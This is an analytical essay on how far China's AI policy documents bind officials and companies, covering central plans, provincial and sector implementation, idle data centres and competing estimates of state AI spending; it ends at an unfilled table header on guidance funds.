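# Are China's AI policy documents binding directives or aspirational signals?

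## What kinds of AI document China issues, and the rival ways of reading them

China publishes its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) as long-term plans, guidelines, laws, regulators' rules and technical standards. Foreign analysts discuss three documents most often. The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 (the 2017 plan) sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the last being to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The interim rules of July 2023 for generative AI services (the generative AI measures) apply to chatbots, image generators and similar products that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The guidelines of August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy, society and government (the AI Plus opinions) cover the decade to 2035.

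China watchers disagree about how much China's AI policy documents reveal. Some read them as orders that officials and companies will carry out, some as signals that each recipient answers in its own way, and some as little more than statements of hope. The disagreement matters most to the many people who forecast China's AI progress from these documents. Lin (2026) writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that the 2030 goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. A forecaster who reads that goal as an order can use 2030 as a date in the forecast, while one who reads it as a hope learns what Chinese leaders wanted in 2017 and needs other evidence for the date.

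### Who issues what, and with what force

The Communist Party's central leadership sets the direction. Its Politburo held study sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025, and officials treat the general secretary's remarks at such sessions as guidance. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into plans, guidelines and regulations. *China's New AI Plan*, the ChinaTalk newsletter's commentary on the AI Plus opinions, describes the State Council as one step below the Politburo and as the coordinating body for 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) are both under the State Council and matter a good deal for AI.

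The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, fits the hierarchy less neatly. It writes rules for companies as a state agency would but reports directly to the Party's Central Committee, as Karman Lucero points out in DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020). Technical committees of officials, company engineers and academics draft the standards.

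A document's legal force depends more on its form than on who issued it. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which companies must obey, but it also issues plans and opinions, which give companies no legal duties.

| Form | Usual issuer | Who has to comply | Money and penalties | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope, companies included | Penalties, including fines | Cybersecurity Law (in force since 2017) |
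| Administrative regulation | State Council | Everyone within its scope | Penalties | Network data security regulations (in force since 2025) |
| Measures, including interim measures | CAC or ministries, often jointly | Companies and people within their scope | Penalties within limits set by higher law; no budget | Generative AI measures (2023) |
| Mandatory technical standard | National standards authorities | Companies within its scope | Penalties under other laws | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) |
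| Recommended technical standard | National standards authorities | Nobody, unless a rule or contract requires it | None of its own | Security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Plan | State Council, ministries, provinces | Lower officials, through the chain of command | Sometimes funding channels; rarely a full budget | 2017 plan |
| Opinions | State Council, ministries, provinces | Lower officials, through the chain of command | Usually neither | AI Plus opinions (2025) |
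| Voluntary framework | Standards committees, industry bodies | Nobody | None | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) |

Two of these labels mislead English readers. "Interim" measures have full legal force; the word means that the regulator expects to revise them. "Opinions" from the State Council carry much more weight than the English word suggests. China's constitution makes every local government subordinate to the State Council, so a governor who receives an opinion has received an instruction. Superiors enforce it only by promoting or sidelining officials according to how they respond, not through lawsuits. "Binding" can therefore mean either that the state can enforce a document against companies through law, or that higher officials can enforce it on lower ones through their careers.

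The label "recommended standard" can also mislead. A company may in principle ignore such a standard, but it risks having its filing rejected if the CAC uses that standard to judge filings (the registration that some AI services need before they can open to the public).

### Where the three main documents fit

The 2017 plan gave AI a higher priority in government policy. According to *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), government documents before 2016 presented AI as one useful technology among many; the plan gathered the state's aims for it in one document. Lucero counts at least fifteen central agencies that helped draft it. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) places the plan in a "Go-Go Era" of state planning, heavy investment and little regulation, when China's success in 5G had strengthened officials' belief in state-led development.

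In legal form, *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (State Council, 2017) is an instruction to officials. China's State Council addressed it to the provinces and ministries with the words "please carefully implement". The full text, which readers abroad mostly know through DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), ends with a section on implementation. The science ministry was to host an implementation office. Officials were to break the plan into tasks, name the units responsible, draw up yearly schedules and hold annual assessments. The plan has no overall budget. It tells officials to make full use of existing funds and attract private capital, and it gives the market the dominant role in allocating resources.

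Only the generative AI measures create legal duties for companies. The CAC issued them jointly with six other agencies, and the duties cover matters such as training data, content and user protection. Penalties mostly come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. A forecaster can learn from the measures what a Chinese chatbot may lawfully do, but almost nothing about how good it will be, because they include no spending or targets.

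The AI Plus opinions have a similar legal standing to the 2017 plan but looser arrangements for implementation. In *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, China's State Council (2025) again wrote to provinces and ministries, assigned coordination to the NDRC, and told every region to adapt the work to local conditions. The verbs are mostly "support", "encourage", "explore" and "accelerate". The State Council promised more fiscal and financial help without naming a sum, set numerical targets for adoption without dividing them among ministries and provinces, and attached no penalty to failure. Trivium China, in *The AI Plus initiative*, a consultancy's note from the week of publication, nonetheless called the document both a "high-level directive" and a "blueprint". Those terms fit the document's rank but slightly overstate its contents.

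### A blueprint to execute

In Washington, the most common reading is that these documents are plans the Chinese state will carry out. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, urged Americans in its 2021 final report to take seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade. By then, many already assumed that China was making a single coordinated effort. Zeng (2020), who criticizes this view in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, quotes a 2019 report to Congress that says most analysts think China's "whole-of-government" approach has a distinct advantage over the American one.

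Recent examples concern open models, which are AI systems that anyone can download and adapt. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes open models and factory automation as one self-reinforcing strategy. In its account, open models lower the computing power a factory needs to use AI, wider use produces industrial data, and the data becomes an advantage that export controls on advanced chips do not reach. The commission titled a chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights".

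On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China went further, writing in their joint investigation that the State Council had "explicitly directed" the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They presented the spread of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to create dependence. The House Select Committee on China (2026) repeated this charge in the title of the accompanying press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

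The committees' phrase closely resembles point 11 of the AI Plus opinions, in which the State Council undertakes to "support" open-source communities, to "encourage" universities to give credit for open-source work, and to develop "internationally influential" projects and tools. Officials could reasonably treat that as a direction, but it does not oblige any company to publish a model. The committees have better evidence in the state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that they say keep leading developers going through heavy losses. They also note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees see this as the point at which a cheap product becomes an expensive dependency, but it could equally mean that the government has not decided how open it wants to be.

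People who hold the blueprint reading have good reasons for it. The implementation section of the 2017 plan lists what a serious planner would want, and it opens with a call to "carry out the blueprint to the end". The chairmen of the two House committees also point to other industries, beginning with Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI, whose products were widely used in American networks and agencies before Washington acted. But the record in telecoms equipment doesn't show that the same would happen in AI, and it leaves open how much of that success came from plans.

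Johnson (2025) makes the most detailed textual case that a single strategy runs through the documents. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that the Party has pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks) increasingly openly since 2017. Matthew Johnson starts with a research topic in the 2017 plan, mathematical models and theory for "general" AI, and with Xi Jinping's call to the Politburo in 2018 for breakthroughs at the frontier. The term then appears in institutions and local policy. Beijing's government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI in 2020. The city adopted measures in 2023 that included exploring "new paths" to AGI, Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai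 issued a notice that divided the field into parts such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson argues that the AI Plus opinions complete the sequence by tying AGI to national goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The local documents are the strong part of this argument because they name AGI as the goal. The last step is weaker because the AI Plus opinions do not contain the term AGI, and Johnson treats their targets for smart devices and software agents as targets for "applied AGI". He also holds that frontier research and everyday deployment are two pillars of one policy, so passages on model design and farm machinery both count as support for his thesis, and it is hard to think of anything the State Council could have written about AI that would count against it.

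Other specialists disagree, and read the same documents as plans for applying AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a tool and that AGI is not their goal. ChinaTalk's commentary likewise describes the AI Plus opinions as focused on industrial and social applications rather than "abstract visions" of AGI. This reading is closer to what the State Council wrote in 2025, but it explains less well why Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai were writing AGI into their own policies, unless those governments had their own reasons.

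### A text in its institutional setting

DigiChina, a project that began at the think tank New America and became a joint venture with Stanford University in 2019, translates documents in full and asks several specialists to comment on them, often separately. The 2017 plan was one of its first large translations. In one sentence, the four translators introduced it as an "important aspirational document" that sets out a "top-level design blueprint", phrases that match the two sides of the later dispute. The two descriptions are compatible, because a design can be real and detailed before anyone knows how to build it.

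The translators then split into three camps. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers put the plan in the tradition of central planning, in which the leadership identifies a fundamental tension in society and officials derive a cascade of smaller problems from it. He likened the result to a Santa's list, with many wishes and few methods, and thought the drafters had included some passages only to soothe feelings within the bureaucracy. But he warned against dismissing the plan, because drafting such a text takes real political capital and considerable resources would follow.

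Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the plan served the science ministry, which was losing influence but had managed to link AI to nearly every major science programme and secure the implementation office for itself. They doubted that planners would lead the field in substance, because private companies had the data and could pay for the talent. Elsa Kania saw an extensive agenda backed by sustained focus and significant funding, and thought China might surpass the United States. The text only partly supports her on funding, because the plan relies heavily on existing money.

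These accounts are more compatible than they look. A ministry that wants to stay relevant has a strong incentive to write a detailed agenda and then push it. Two years later, DigiChina set the three accounts side by side again in *AI Policy and China*, a collection with contributions from 14 specialists. Its introduction credits Chinese officials, businesspeople and researchers with remarkable efforts since 2017, and adds that the plan's drafters might admit their dozen-year targets were "educated guesses".

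Lucero's contribution raised a possibility that neither the hawks nor the sceptics had made much of, that a plan can hinder its own implementation. He had already warned against taking the government's ambitions at face value in a law journal article, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation and China's Future* (Lucero, 2019). In his DigiChina piece, he argued that the 2017 plan signalled political control as well as intent, telling domestic institutions that the Party would rule AI. Officials who are under that pressure and unsure of the correct course may find it safest to do nothing. If he is right, a document with great authority can still lead to less action on hard questions, such as how to regulate a new technology.

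This method seldom yields a forecast, but it helps with details such as a sentence on jobs in the AI Plus opinions. In the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the State Council wants more use of AI in assessing employment risk, while in ChinaTalk's it wants more assessment of the employment risk that AI creates. Those are different policies. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he thinks the sentence is one of the more significant in the document, as a sign that Chinese policymakers have begun to worry about unemployment.

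### A signal that depends on who responds

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the big plans as call-and-response policy, in which the central leadership announces a priority and leaves officials and firms to decide how to act on it. On this view, the incentives of those officials and firms matter more than a document's wording.

When the State Council issues an opinion, according to ChinaTalk, copies go down through the lower levels of government, where ambitious officials "study" them and search the wording for hints of what Beijing will reward. ChinaTalk considers the adoption targets in the AI Plus opinions "more symbolic than rigorous", because there is no objective way to measure whether China has met them. It expects them to influence officials anyway, since a province can show loyalty by launching a programme. Companies look for hints too.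 One of the drafters, the legal scholar Zhou Hui, said in an interview that the group had agreed that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk. An entrepreneur can infer from this and from the document's favourable language about consumer products that a crackdown is unlikely soon.

Zeng goes further and calls China's AI strategy "a loose slogan rather than a concrete policy plan". He argues that the vagueness is deliberate. Local governments are mainly responsible for economic growth and compete for capital, talent and central support, so the central government needs wording broad enough for all of them to adopt. On his account, the many provincial AI plans after 2017 look like national coordination, but much of the activity is rivalry, and some of it is the relabelling of projects that provinces had already started. The Leiden Asia Centre (2025) reached a compatible view of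 the more recent period, finding that China's AI policymaking is "highly contested" among many actors despite the national government's influence.

This reading has its own weakness, because it can explain a province's action as a response to the signal and its inaction as a lack of reason to respond. It can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand which officials and firms have a reason to respond, and what they would do. Zeng's version can be tested. If it is right, nearly every province should produce a document, but what provinces do in practice should follow local economic interests more closely than Beijing's priorities.

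### Three questions in one dispute

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a document is legally binding, whether it changes what people do, and whether it predicts results.

The legal question is the easiest, since a lawyer can mostly answer it from a document's form. The generative AI measures bind companies, while the 2017 plan and the AI Plus opinions instruct officials but do not bind companies.

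However, a document's legal force is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to "respect social morality", but Lucero, citing the *People's Daily*, reports that it has been difficult to shape conduct with such language. Creemers expected the 2017 plan to move considerable resources, though it imposes no legal duty on any company. Testing that expectation requires knowing what provinces and companies were doing before the plan appeared and what they would probably have done without it.

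Whether a plan predicts the future correctly is a separate question. Triolo and Webster thought in August 2017 that the momentum of private companies would put China among the leading countries in several uses of AI by 2030, and that the state's planning might not be the reason. If so, a goal in the plan can be met even if the plan did little to bring it about. Officials can also spend heavily on a priority and still miss the target. Which of these happened with the last plan matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much weight to put on the next one, though it may not matter to a forecaster who only wants to know where China will be in 2030.

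## How a national plan becomes local action

The State Council sets priorities for AI but carries out very little of the policy itself, and others can change what it asked for at every step. Ministries and provinces write their own plans. Local officials then offer companies subsidies, contracts and sites in industrial parks. Companies and investors decide whether to accept, and some of the resulting projects fail.

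### A wish list for ambitious officials

Seven months after the 2017 plan appeared, Sheehan described this process in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). He thought AI would differ from China's high-speed rail network because private companies would do most of the work. Many observers had put the AI plan in the same tradition as the rail network. Central officials drew up that network, state-owned companies largely built it, and the central government spent about $360 billion on it in a decade.

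He also noted that the plan's strategic goals, including world leadership by 2030, take up 530 words in English, while its list of tasks takes up 6,704 and covers hundreds of items, among them maritime robots, parcel sorting and smart fisheries. A mayor can do little about world leadership but can buy a camera system or open a research centre. Sheehan therefore called the plan a "wish list" from which local officials pick whatever they can deliver. The Party doesn't publish its criteria for promoting officials, so he is inferring that this work helps their careers, but the inference is reasonable given the State Council's public endorsement of AI.

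Local officials and institutions soon announced projects. The new city of Xiong'an worked with Baidu to demonstrate self-driving vehicles. Police in Beijing's Changping district spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software that tracks people on security cameras, and an engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that set up there. A company that moves to Nanjing for the subsidy counts as growth for Nanjing, even if it only does what it would have done in another city.

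Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption, and thought central leaders had accepted this as a trade-off. He noted that the central government kept tighter control in some areas, such as AI chips and military projects. He thought the method suited the plan's economic goals better than its scientific ones, because subsidies and public contracts can speed up the spread of a proven technology but may not produce a research breakthrough.

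In September 2025, Sheehan wrote about the AI Plus opinions, calling this approach call-and-response policy and giving investors more weight than he had before. He argued that private money mattered more than subsidies and government contracts, which the best startups had usually avoided because they bring paperwork and bureaucratic ties. Investors rushed in because they expected the leadership's priorities to be profitable. He believes that the 2017 plan and the 2015 Internet Plus campaign, a push to spread internet services through the economy, both sped up their industries, and that such documents have most of their effect within about two years. His evidence is what he saw at the time and what entrepreneurs, investors and students told him. He concedes that nobody can fully separate a plan's effect from existing momentum, and that officials sometimes use a plan to claim credit for what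 was happening anyway.

A plan can also serve as permission to try something new. An official whose experiment fails risks blame, and a State Council document offers some political cover. That cover can matter even where there is little money to spend. Sheehan's examples include universities giving students credit for open-source work and judges deciding whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted material.

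Self-driving cars show the effect of government permission, because they cannot operate on public roads without it. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the 15th Five-Year Plan that robotaxis have expanded to more than 20 Chinese cities. She credits regulators who set up trial zones and then worked out rules on liability and insurance. This is the opposite of the paralysis that Lucero feared. Officials are probably more likely to act when they expect more trouble for doing nothing than for trying and failing.

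### How much room the orders leave

Call-and-response policy requires central authorities to leave choices open. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, tried to measure how often they do by examining 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued from 1978 to 2017. She classed 23% as grey, meaning ambiguous or encouraging experiment. Another 20% were black, meaning they clearly endorsed something, and 14% were red, meaning they clearly forbade something. The remaining 43% were neutral documents, such as notices about meetings and new committees.

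Clear directives outnumbered ambiguous (grey) ones, contrary to the common belief that China's leaders govern mostly through vague slogans. The main exception was new industries, a category that includes AI, e-commerce, ride-hailing and big data. Excluding neutral directives, 59% of the directives in this category were grey, the highest share in any of the 22 policy areas.

In 2011 the State Council issued a red directive capping national water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year. Officials divided the cap into quotas by region, industry and product, and compliance became part of their evaluations. AI policy mostly lacks these mechanisms. For example, the adoption targets in the AI Plus opinions have no such quotas.

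Ang classified directives by counting words. She read more than 190 directives, listed 184 words and phrases that indicate a directive's class ("explore" and "gradually" count as grey), and used a program to score every document. A clustering algorithm then set the cut-offs between the classes. The method gives a long document a single label even if it mixes orders with suggestions. The data end in 2017, the year of the AI plan and three years before the crackdown on big technology companies began.

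Sun, Chang and colleagues, including Ang, addressed some of these problems in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (2025). They collected 337,056 central laws, regulations and ministerial rules from 1949 to March 2023 and split them into about 3.3 million paragraphs. Three trained coders labelled about 6,000 paragraphs under instructions not to rely on keywords alone, and the team trained a language model on those labels to classify the rest. In tests of the detailed categories for directives that call for action, the model was right 87.5% of the time.

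The new scheme also splits the directives that Ang had grouped together as grey. Grey now covers only those that leave open whether officials should act at all, while "charcoal" covers those that clearly call for action but let officials choose the means. Charcoal had a share of 0.91 in both science and technology innovation and digital transformation. Much of what looks vague in Chinese technology policy is therefore probably a clear instruction to act that lets the recipient choose how. That fits Sheehan's account better than Zeng's description of the AI strategy as a loose slogan. But the corpus stops before the AI Plus opinions, and neither study measured whether officials complied.

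### What the provinces took from the 2017 plan

Political scientists call a system fragmented authoritarianism when one party holds power but ministries and local governments control enough money and information to bargain over policy and reshape it. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), looked for signs of this in the response to the 2017 plan. They compared the aims of 580 provincial AI documents from 2017 to 2022 with the central government's aims, and examined which kinds of province responded fastest and most fully.

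Between 2017 and May 2023, local governments issued more than 6,000 policies that mentioned AI and more than 500 with AI in the title. Jiangxi published the first provincial plan about six weeks after the State Council's. Most provinces followed, but seven, including Hebei and Xinjiang, still had no long-term AI plan in May 2023.

The provinces wanted different things from AI than the State Council did. The State Council's plan mentioned international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security eight times. All the provincial plans together mentioned the first 11 times and the second four times. Anhui cited competition as a reason for its plan, but it meant competition with other Chinese provinces. The provincial plans mentioned defence more often, mainly in provinces such as Shaanxi and Sichuan that have large military industries to support. The State Council also wanted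 breakthroughs in basic theory, while the provinces wrote mostly about services, applications and companies.

Provincial targets for economic output are weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the national plan than they seem, because how far they exceed the national target depends heavily on which figures are counted. For 2020, the State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan, and the provincial targets add up to about 432 billion. However, Khanal and colleagues estimated the figures for Beijing, Chongqing, Zhejiang and Hubei from targets for later years. Without those four, the total is 242 billion yuan. Shanghai's 100 billion is for a differently named category, and leaving that out too brings the total to 142 billion, slightly below the national target. That last count is too strict, since it excludes both Shanghai and Beijing, the country's leading AI hub.

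Khanal and colleagues also found that provinces with stronger economies and AI sectors tended to take longer over their plans. They suspect that weaker provinces copied the central text to show loyalty, while stronger ones adapted it to their needs. The pattern has exceptions. Zhejiang, which is rich and has many AI companies, took only 136 days. Guangxi, a poorer region on the border with Vietnam, issued 20 AI policies in the period because its leaders saw AI as a way to build trade with Southeast Asia.

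The city of Beijing leads the country in AI research and industry, but it issued only 13 AI policies, fewer than Guangxi, and did not publish its long-term plan until May 2023. Policy counts are a reasonable measure of how eager officials are to be seen responding, but they don't reliably show where AI is being developed.

### How a signal becomes an incentive

Companies need a stronger reason to act than a governor's enthusiasm, and Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, explains in DigiChina's forum how the state provides one. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls on governments to buy computing services and more domestically developed products. These calls are aspirations on paper, but China's finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 100 million yuan would count as 80 million, so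 a foreign supplier would have to bid less than 80 million to win on price. Energy subsidies have also reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips, and provinces and cities have added their own incentives.

Under these conditions, a company can follow the state's priorities without an order because doing so is cheaper. Sun gives two examples. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and the model developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun attributes Zhipu's choice to public-sector contracts, which now almost require compatibility with Chinese hardware. American export controls gave Zhipu another reason to prepare for Chinese chips, so the contracts may explain only part of its decision.

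Other passages of the Five-Year Plan have no comparable mechanism yet. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, points out in the same forum that the government wants to give companies more scientific data from state-funded projects but has not settled who decides which companies get it. The passages on procurement are a better basis for predicting behaviour, because a buyer and a price advantage are already identifiable.

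### Idle data centres and attempts at restraint

The same incentives can produce projects that nobody needs. According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, citing MIT Technology Review, local governments, state-backed companies and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. Over 150 were operating by early 2025, and up to 80% of the new computing capacity was reportedly unused. AIwire (2025) reports that many of the investors knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. According to TechSpot, one new centre in Zhengzhou struggled to find users even though it gave local technology companies free computing vouchers.

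Poor location added to the problems caused by bad incentives. Developers had begun to need less computing power for training large models and more for running them, and models run best on computers close to users. Many of the new centres were in remote areas, where electricity was cheap. The central government had itself encouraged this through a programme to process the coastal provinces' data in the west. Guizhou was the programme's showcase, and The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* says that the province has not made a profit from its data-centre expansion despite massive subsidies. Guizhou's low rank in economic output, which the article also cites, is weaker evidence because the province was poor long before it had data centres.

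Some of this capacity may still become useful. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based magazine, compares it to the fibre-optic cable that American companies laid in the 1990s, which sat unused after the dot-com crash and later carried the modern internet. The comparison is somewhat generous to the data centres, because AI chips go out of date much faster than cable.

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that new local projects always involved AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The *People's Daily* put his remarks on its front page, and Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) reported them. About six weeks later, the State Council sent the AI Plus opinions to every province. A governor could comply with both the remarks and the opinions by choosing a local speciality,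 but neither identified which provinces should hold back.

The 15th Five-Year Plan contains the same tension. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in its predecessor, which sends local officials a much stronger signal. But in the plan the government also promises to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure". In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China interprets this as an attempt to regain control over where data centres are built, after local governments raced to build them with little regard for demand or grid capacity. The government also plans to keep building a national network that sends computing work to underused centres, so it is trying to salvage past investments as well as prevent new mistakes.

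The provinces' own plans for 2026 to 2030 give an early indication of how they have responded. The Digital China Summit (2026) reports that 27 provinces have made high-quality datasets a priority, but only nine are supporting general-purpose large models. China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*, a summary of Chinese reporting, finds that the major provinces differ in how they want to use AI (Zhejiang, for example, is concentrating on AI computers, phones and wearables) but favour the same new industries, such as robotics and low-altitude aviation. Provinces seem to specialise where a project is expensive and few of them have the necessary companies, but they are still crowding into industries that are cheap to enter, despite Xi's question.

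### From the AI Plus opinions to numbers someone can count

Sheehan expected the AI Plus opinions to lead to a series of plans for individual sectors. Ministries responsible for energy and transport published theirs within weeks, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted at the time. The energy plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), cites the State Council's AI Plus opinions by document number and is addressed to provincial energy officials, state-owned enterprises and industry associations.

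Eight departments issued the manufacturing plan, according to Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026). CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* describes the plan's appendices as unusually detailed for a national AI policy. The education ministry published its plan, translated as CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), in April 2026. MIIT then issued plans for communications, covered in Xinhua's *China issues three-year plan to boost AI integration with information, communications sector* (2026), and software, covered in Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026).

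The sector plans are easier to check than the State Council's own adoption targets:

| Sector plan | Published | Deadline | Main countable targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | September 2025 | 2027 | At least 5 specialised models in deep use, 10 demonstration projects, 100 technical standards | CSET |
| Manufacturing | January 2026 | 2027 | 3 to 5 general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical uses | CSET |
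| Communications | June 2026 | 2028 | More than 30 high-value uses | Xinhua |
| Software | September 2026 | 2028 | AI coding tools and platforms in over 20,000 major companies, 100 benchmark applications, at least 5 open-source projects | Xinhua |

Officials can count 100 datasets, but the count doesn't measure whether they help any factory work better. Many of the targets also depend on a judgement, such as whether an industrial agent is "high-level". If the ministries that set the targets also make those judgements, they should be able to report success easily. The software target is more informative because it concerns use by companies, but how informative it is depends largely on whether a company that has bought a coding tool counts the same as one that relies on it.

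Guangdong, China's biggest provincial economy, shows how a local plan can go further. In October 2025 it published a three-year plan for AI in manufacturing that aims to channel more than 20 billion yuan into AI by 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025). Baptista's *China's Biggest Province Vows to Embed AI Throughout Economy* reports that a provincial official later said Guangdong would steer state capital towards advanced manufacturing, including AI. Few targets in these documents are easier to check, because this one gives a sum and a date, but a proper check would still require knowing whether private investment counts and how much of the money the province had already planned to spend.

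Guangdong was pursuing AI well before the State Council issued the AI Plus opinions. *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries*, adopted in 2024 and translated by CSET, already set a goal of raising the province's computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027. The new plan may have added to this effort or mostly renamed it.

Provinces can also act before the central government does. The Jiangsu provincial government announced its own three-year plan for AI in industrial software in August 2026 (*Action Plan for Developing "AI+" Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued*, 2026), about two weeks before news of MIIT's national software plan. Jiangsu's officials had some warning, since an MIIT vice minister had promised a national plan in April (CCTV, *China-Software Industry/Development*, 2026). It is therefore hard to tell from the order of publication who influenced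 whom.

MIIT has meanwhile returned to something like the wish list of 2017. On October 15, 2026, it released a catalogue of more than 1,000 "high-value" uses of AI across 20 sectors, from steel to consumer electronics, which research institutes and companies helped write. Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases AI "Industry Roadmap," Automotive Listed as Key Empowerment Area* (2026) describes it as a reference for industry. Local officials looking for a project to back now have a longer and more practical list than they had in 2017.

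## Whether money and results follow the plans

Local officials can act on a list like MIIT's only if somebody pays for the projects. The figures foreigners have cited for China's yearly AI spending range from $138 million to $70 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

### Three figures for AI spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. She didn't mention research or government money, and her method is not public, but commentators often treated the $70 billion as state research spending. One opinion article compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, even though the $70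 billion covered a whole country's AI spending and not just one department's research budget.

In the CSET study *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to estimate public spending on AI research. They started from finance ministry accounts, which show that central and local governments spent 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) on research and development in 2018. Because the accounts don't separate AI from other fields, Acharya and Arnold estimated its share in two programmes that publish project descriptions. AI received about 1 to 3% of grants from the main funder of basic research. For applied research, they examined 594 projects in the National Key R&D Programs. Only 22 explicitly mentioned AI or its methods, but 85 qualified if robotics and "smart" systems were included, so they put AI's share of the funding at about 3 to 10%.

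They then applied these shares to the whole civilian research budget. For the military, they assumed that science spending the ministry had not explained might be for defence, and that AI made up a similar share of it. The total was between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. They were very uncertain about that range but more confident that the total was not in the tens of billions.

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found only $138 million for the same year. The researchers, at the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, wanted a figure comparable with US federal spending on non-defence AI research. They therefore looked at three central government programmes and counted only projects whose main subject was AI under the US government's definition, which puts robotics in a separate category. They call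 the result a lower bound.

The two studies differ less on the programmes they both examined than on their totals. For the same three programmes, Colvin and colleagues put CSET's figures at $211 million to $452 million, about one and a half to three times their own. Most of the remaining difference arises because CSET extrapolated from a few programmes to the whole budget. Colvin and colleagues declined to do so because the two programmes with adequate data cover only about 10% of government non-defence research spending, and both teams had examined programmes they already knew included AI. If AI makes up a smaller share of the other 90%, even CSET's estimate is too high.

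Neither study supports the idea that the state was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. They also can't show whether money followed the 2017 plan, because each covers only one year. Showing this would take figures from before and after the plan, calculated the same way.

### Funds that raise about half of what they announce

The figures for government guidance funds are much larger. Ministries, provinces and cities set up these public-private funds to invest in priority industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) explains that the government sponsor sets a fundraising target, contributes some of the money and usually seeks 70 to 80% from other investors. Many of those investors are state-owned companies and banks.

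Foreign commentators have sometimes treated spending targets as money already spent. For example, they compared a $15 billion AI fund announced by Tianjin with US federal research budgets. Colvin and colleagues point out that the sum did not appear to be annual, meant for research, or already paid out.

The research firm Zero2IPO tracks how much the funds raise. CSET has published the firm's figures for 2022, and Leia Wang, a Carnegie scholar, gives those for the end of 2024 in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The table combines both with the earlier count from Luong and colleagues.

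| Date | Funds | Target (trillion yuan) | Raised (trillion yuan) | Share of target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
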